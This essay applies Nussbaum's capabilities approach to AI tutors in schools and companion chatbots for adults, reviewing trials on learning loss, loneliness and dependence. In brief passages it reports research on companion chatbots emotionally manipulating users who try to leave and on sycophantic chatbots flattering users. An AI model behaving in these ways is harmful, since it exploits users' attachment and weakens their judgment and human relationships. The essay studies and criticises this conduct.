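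None of these trials shows what pupils remember years later. *Beyond Passive Viewing* (2026) tested 58 university students after two weeks, but some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. *StudentBench* (2026) found that adults preparing for the GRE, an exam for graduate school, gained as much at first from AI tutors as from human ones. It explains that longer studies are rare because they cost more and because AI improves so quickly that the tutors are out of date before the results appear. Schools therefore have to choose tutors without evidence of what pupils will be able to do as adults, which is what matters most for Nussbaum's theory.

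### How much learning may a child lose?

Nussbaum's reasoning for compulsory schooling would also justify a school in making a pupil attempt a problem before she gets help, even if she would rather have the answer. The Turkish and English results support this rule, since children can't sensibly choose to accept a loss they don't notice. Adults may be better judges. Contractor and Reyes found that the undergraduates who had access to AI predicted its effect on their scores fairly accurately.

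Nussbaum's rule that destroying a child's capabilities is "off-limits" comes from her discussion of selling organs, taking hard drugs and playing dangerous sports, and she doesn't say how much damage counts as destruction. The loss in Turkey was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, cite estimates that equate 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months of schooling. By that conversion, the Turkish pupils would have lost between eight months and a year of school in six hours of classes, which is absurd. Scores shift much more easily on a short exam about a topic pupils have just practised than on a general test of several years' learning. The loss was real but narrow, and another lesson might have repaired it.

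The same loss would be more serious if it spread to every topic and lasted. Suppose a pupil needs 50 out of 100 in basic mathematics by the time she leaves school. A 17 per cent loss would lower one pupil's score from 80 to 66 and another's from 55 to 46. Only the second pupil would fall below the threshold, and on Nussbaum's theory her better homework marks could not make up for that, even though she would still know some mathematics.

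The theory therefore condemns some losses that are far less severe than destruction. The ban on destroying children's capabilities adds that such destruction is impermissible even if the child or her parents consent. A sensible test of destruction is whether the child could realistically recover before she grows up. A pupil who missed some practice on parallel lines could catch up, but a girl who leaves school at eight to work for wages usually could not.

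A habit of giving up would be harder to repair than a gap in geometry, because every subject takes persistence. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people persisted less and did worse on their own after AI had helped them. They contrast current AI systems with good mentors, who put a person's growth ahead of immediate results. Nobody has shown that this effect lasts from childhood into adult life. But a school that already has good teachers and textbooks would take a risk with its pupils' futures if it used a plain chatbot mainly to raise their practice marks.

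### Do children have a claim to AI?

Keeping AI away from children can also harm them. Buccella (2022), in *“AI for all” is a matter of social justice*, argues that a just society owes its members access to AI. She reasons that a society can guarantee a capability only by giving people access to whatever that capability depends on, and that some capabilities now depend on AI because AI is changing what they are.

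Buccella compares AI to bicycles in a city that has no other transport. The government would owe everyone the use of a bicycle and a chance to learn how bicycles work, but it should not penalise people who prefer to walk. Applied to schools, this would mean giving pupils an AI tutor, teaching them how it can go wrong and letting them refuse it. Under Nussbaum's rule, the school could still require a child who refused the tutor to learn the mathematics some other way.

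The weak step is the claim that AI changes what the capabilities are. Buccella assumes that a technology can do this, but admits she has no principled test for when this has happened. Her examples from education include online degrees, language apps and software that reads text aloud. Most of these look like new ways of gaining the same capability, since a child who learns to read with an app is still learning to read.

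Her conclusion can hold without that step. The state owes a girl the ability to read, so if an AI tutor is the only available way for her to learn, the state owes her the tutor or something that works as well. This version also explains why the girl has no claim to a plain chatbot where it would make her learn less.

Every class in the Turkish study had just had a lesson from a mathematics teacher, so the results don't show that a chatbot is worse than no teaching. In an Indian village where the teacher rarely turns up, even a mediocre AI tutor might be an improvement. Suppose the threshold for education is 5, and a girl there would reach 3 without a tutor and 5 with one. Withholding the tutor to protect her from becoming dependent on AI would leave her below the threshold.

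But the trials in poorer countries used AI tutors alongside teachers. Marginal Revolution's *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025) quotes the evaluators of a six-week programme in Nigeria, who found that pupils did better on pen-and-paper tests of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Teachers guided the after-school sessions, so extra teaching may account for part of the gain. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) describes an eight-week, teacher-led trial of an AI tutor in mathematics. The trial raised scores, but DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still lists achieving the strongest gains for the neediest pupils as a goal. The evidence that AI tutors work is therefore weakest for children without a teacher, for whom the access argument is strongest.

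A remote human tutor might fill some of that gap. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors checked the messages an AI drafted for pupils and approved the vast majority without changes. If one tutor could supervise many conversations at once, a village school might get some expert help before it gets a reliable teacher. The girl would still have a claim to a school with teachers and classmates, and a government that used the AI tutor as an excuse to stop hiring teachers would be failing her.

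Giving every child a login isn't enough either. The education researcher Susanna Loeb told LA School Report that the biggest finding about AI tutoring so far is "that the take-up is very low". A pupil may have a laptop but no quiet place to work, or may read too poorly to follow written hints. These are conversion factors, and a school would have to deal with them before it could claim to have given that pupil the opportunity.

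Unequal access to AI tutors could be unjust even if every child reached the minimum. Nussbaum cites Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in a case about Texas schools that plainly unequal education raises a question of basic fairness. She adds that education may have to be equal or nearly equal to be adequate. So it could be a problem on her theory if rich schools bought carefully designed tutors while poor schools relied on free chatbots.

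### Tutors that make pupils do the work

GPT Tutor shows that design can remove part of the apparent trade-off. Pupils kept the higher practice scores and avoided the measured loss on the exam. But they learned no more than pupils with textbooks, so the 127 per cent improvement in practice didn't visibly improve their learning. The tutor had the correct solutions and was designed not to give them away, and the experiment didn't test these two features separately. Withholding the solutions probably mattered more, since pupils with the plain chatbot were mostly copying.

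Newer designs are meant to produce a lasting gain. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, pupils practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor and took a test a week later. Half the pupils in each group also had to get three questions in a row right after making a mistake, according to FutureEd. Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Pupils who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule showed the most promising results a week later, although their gains were only marginally significant. The rule alone did not improve later scores.

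Chung and colleagues varied the order of the problems given to 770 pupils at ten Taipei high schools during a five-month Python programming course. All the pupils had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a serious effort. For half of them, an algorithm also chose how hard the next problem should be, based on their code changes and their conversations with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

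On a final exam without devices, the pupils with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others. Beginners gained 0.22 and experienced pupils almost nothing, which is the right pattern if the aim is to bring everyone up to a threshold. All the pupils had the same chatbot, so the result doesn't show that AI tutoring beats ordinary teaching. Both groups finished about the same number of problems, but the pupils with adaptive ones spent more time and made more attempts, so the gain seems to have come from extra effort. Some of that time may have been taken from play, which is also on Nussbaum's list, though a little extra homework is unlikely to take a child below the threshold for play.

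A guarded tutor could also fail the pupils who need it most. A girl who lacks the basics may spend a whole lesson getting hints she can't use. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether such tutors change their help when a pupil stays stuck. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* offers some encouraging evidence. Disadvantaged pupils used an AI system that discussed strategy but could not supply answers, and it helped them manage their own learning, though the study calls for longer follow-up.

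A school's guarded tutor also can't stop a pupil from opening an ordinary chatbot at home. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of American college students in science and technology subjects, in which 46 per cent used AI as a shortcut to answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students began finishing word problems faster when unsupervised, and later did worse on such problems in supervised tests. The researchers couldn't see which students had used AI, so other changes over those years may explain part of the decline.

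Schools can make copying less attractive by changing how they mark. If the exam alone had counted in Turkey, pupils would have gained nothing by copying answers in practice. Flexible hours in Kerala similarly made it easier for children to attend school and still earn. But pupils who think they are learning may keep copying. A short quiz without AI after each practice session would show them and their teacher what they could do alone, while they still had time to practise more.

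## Companion chatbots: may adults trade away their own capabilities?

A school may make a pupil do her own algebra because her capabilities as an adult depend on it, but nobody can set an adult a similar rule for his evenings. If he talks to a chatbot instead of seeing his friends, and the friendships lapse, he seems to have freely traded some affiliation for comfort. Nussbaum gives people wide freedom not to use their capabilities, but she is less sure whether they may destroy those capabilities.

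A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to for company or emotional support. Some companies build apps for this purpose, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. About 4 per cent did so every day.

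### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, including tests of a single conversation and of repeated use. The researchers measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion. In the last study they asked only afterwards, because being asked twice might itself prompt people to report an improvement, and they again found that the companion helped.

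The benefit looks smaller next to other things a lonely person could do. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9 per cent. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But new students are unusually well placed to find company, and a housebound man may have nobody to text.

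Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The chatbot users' desire to connect with other people rose over the first two weeks, so using a companion does not always reduce that desire. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the study had 183 participants and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

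### Attachment and contact with other people

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks and randomly varied how they used it. Some typed, while others spoke to a neutral or an engaging voice. Some had personal conversations, some had impersonal ones and some could talk about anything. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

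People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how they would have done without one.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned the adults in their survey to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but this lead fell to 4 points by the end. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference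 to people's emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which can be an early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants. The warm versions produced roughly one more case for every 23 people than the cold ones did, and because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the warm versions caused the difference. It is not evidence of addiction, because the study measured wanting by people's sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

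Attachment to a chatbot matters less for affiliation if people still enjoy their friends' company. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 American adults over three weeks. Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that took their side, a neutral one or a challenging one, or had no chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated their satisfaction with human contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people as before. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

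Longer use of companion chatbots may reduce contact with other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Living with AI Companions* that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users interact less with others. The prediction doesn't establish cause, since someone might turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away.

Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a better test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended,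 the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

The result concerns AI assistants in general more than companions, because 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mostly for practical purposes. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help when they went without it. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and the most attached users would probably have refused.

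### Handing over judgment

A chatbot can also affect practical reason if users ask it what to think or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Claude itself rated the conversations for three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, let Claude make their moral judgments, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

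Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which Claude found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote the full text of romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and users seem to have sent them almost unchanged.

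These figures measure risk, and signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, for instance by sending a message they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

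The study does not show that anyone lost the capability of practical reason. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates her views may still be able to write her own. In Nussbaum's terms, she has failed to use practical reason on that occasion but may still have the capability. Researchers would have to follow such users for months to find out whether they become worse at deciding for themselves, and this study looked only at single conversations. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than average, so a company can't rely on customer ratings to detect the problem.

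### What may an adult give up?

Nussbaum would let someone who could have friends choose to live as a hermit. Arneson thinks government should sometimes promote functioning as well as capability, for example by using its power to make people live healthily. Nussbaum disagrees because she values choice highly. But she makes an exception for respect, so a government may not give each citizen a penny to spend on respectful treatment and then humiliate anyone who keeps it. She adds that nearly everyone who uses the capabilities approach would ban slavery, even under a voluntary contract.

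Arneson's objection applies beyond health. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, lists him among critics who argue that a theory based on a view of human flourishing should take into account whether people actually flourish. Suppose a town has clubs, parks and friendly neighbours, but everyone stays at home with a chatbot until they die. Nussbaum says that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them. But a government can't do much to promote friendship directly. If it fined people for staying at home, some might go to a chess club to avoid the fine, but that wouldn't make them friends with anyone there. The government would do better to make company cheaper and easier to find, which Nussbaum can support because it improves people's opportunities.

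Nussbaum's earlier view was closer to Arneson's. As Begon shows, she wrote in *Women and Human Development* that governments may sometimes promote functioning itself in health, dignity, affiliation and practical reason. Companion chatbots affect the last two most directly. She also thought that the state would often be justified in stopping adults from permanently signing away a major capability, even if nobody had coerced them. By 2011 she treated acts that seem to destroy a capability as a matter of reasonable disagreement, and left many such cases to the political process. She found reasonable safety rules plausible, such as a ban on boxing without gloves, which would be acceptable unless public debate showed that the ban made a dignified life impossible for someone.

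Begon counts Rutger Claassen's *Capability Paternalism* (2014) among the works that criticize Nussbaum's theory as too paternalist. An exception for protecting people's future capabilities could grow, because most abilities weaken with disuse. A government could claim to protect affiliation by limiting how long adults talk to chatbots, or to protect play by making them take up a sport. The exception stays narrow if it covers only losses that are severe and hard to reverse, which would exclude a man who has become shy after a winter indoors.

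### A user who could still make friends

Marta is a translator who has lunch with her colleagues but turns down most invitations because she prefers an evening with her chatbot. Like a person who fasts while there is food in the house, she could see more people but chooses not to. Because she still has the opportunity, she is not below the threshold for affiliation and has not traded away a capability, so Nussbaum would not interfere with her choice.

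Begon would respect Marta's choice more fully. Nussbaum defines capabilities as opportunities for particular valuable functionings, but Begon wants to redefine them as opportunities to control the central areas of one's life. On Begon's view, Marta is entitled to run her social life as she likes, and the state need not regard the close friendship she declines as the better option. Both philosophers would reach the same verdict in this case. Marta would still be prudent to keep a few friendships, because a company can end its service at any time and leave her with little capability security.

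Marta's choice also has to be her own, and a company can interfere with that. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) sent goodbye messages from simulated users to the chatbots on six companion platforms and collected 1,200 replies. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some chatbots implied that leaving would hurt them, and others carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. Because the users were simulated, these replies show how the apps behave but not how often real people stay. A rule against such tactics would take away nothing Marta wants, so the state can impose it without paternalism.

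### A user whose ability has weakened

Owen had several friends at 25. Since then he has spent hours every night with a chatbot that always agrees with him. At 30 he finds that other people take too long to understand him, and he loses his temper when they argue. He never chose to become worse at friendship, and he may not have noticed it happening. So although he chose to have every one of those conversations, we can't conclude that he consented to the loss.

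No trial has shown a decline like Owen's. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. Trials lasting a few weeks can't show what would happen over five years. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, since people who stopped using AI were seeing more of other people within two weeks.

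If Owen can recover with practice, his loss is not permanent, and the government has no good reason to forbid him the chatbot. But if he has fallen below the threshold for affiliation, he has a claim to help, such as group therapy. Nussbaum bases that claim on his dignity, so it doesn't lapse because his own choices contributed to the problem. He may refuse the help, and if he accepts it, he would still have to do some of the work of rebuilding his friendships himself.

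The company has a larger responsibility to Owen than to Marta. It can see how many hours he spends talking and study whether users like him withdraw from other people over a year or more. It can't meet this responsibility by letting him choose the chatbot's personality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

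Default settings matter too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical AI model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. A safety rule could require companies to test for long-term harm and make their chatbots less flattering by default. Like a rule about boxing gloves, it would reduce the damage but let adults keep using chatbots.

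### A user who never had the chance

Ines left school at 13 to look after her sick mother, and at 24 she has never had a close friend. She says her chatbot is all the company she needs. Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, writes that adaptive preferences result when people adjust their desires to their expectations, so that very little may satisfy them. Ines hardly knows what she is turning down, so, like Li Wei, she still has a claim to human company however content she is. Paid care for her mother would give her some free evenings, and a class or a club would give her somewhere to go.

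The state should not take the chatbot away, since at the moment she would be alone without it. By the baseline argument, she has lost no friendships to the chatbot, because she had none.

Marta and Ines may describe their preferences in the same words, so an official could not tell them apart by asking whether they were happy. Begon wants to protect people with unusual preferences, and some people do want very little company. The official would do better to ask what each woman could do if she changed her mind. Marta could accept the next invitation, while Ines would not know whom to call. If Ines had a year of free evenings, made some friends and then went back to her chatbot, her choice would deserve the same respect as Marta's.

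The company should not tell Ines that its product can replace friends. It could help her find some, for example by introducing her to another user who wants to talk. The student trial reported by UBC News suggests that even a daily text from a stranger may reduce loneliness more than a supportive chatbot does. A local council could run a scheme like that for very little money, though Ines might need help to take part if she finds strangers frightening.

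### When many people make the same choice

Marta's evenings at home also affect the colleagues who invited her. One refusal does them little harm, and nobody has a right to her company. But if most people in a small town made the same choice, a friendly and confident newcomer might find nobody to meet. She would keep her internal capability for affiliation but lack the combined capability, which also requires other people to be available.

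No study has measured this effect across a whole town, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had to do without AI asked relatives for recipes and discussed ideas with colleagues. So ordinary assistants could reduce contact between people even if nobody wanted an AI friend. The newcomer can't consent to such a loss on her neighbours' behalf or reverse it by giving up her own chatbot. The state therefore has a reason to pay for libraries, clubs and other places where people meet, even if every chatbot user in town is content.
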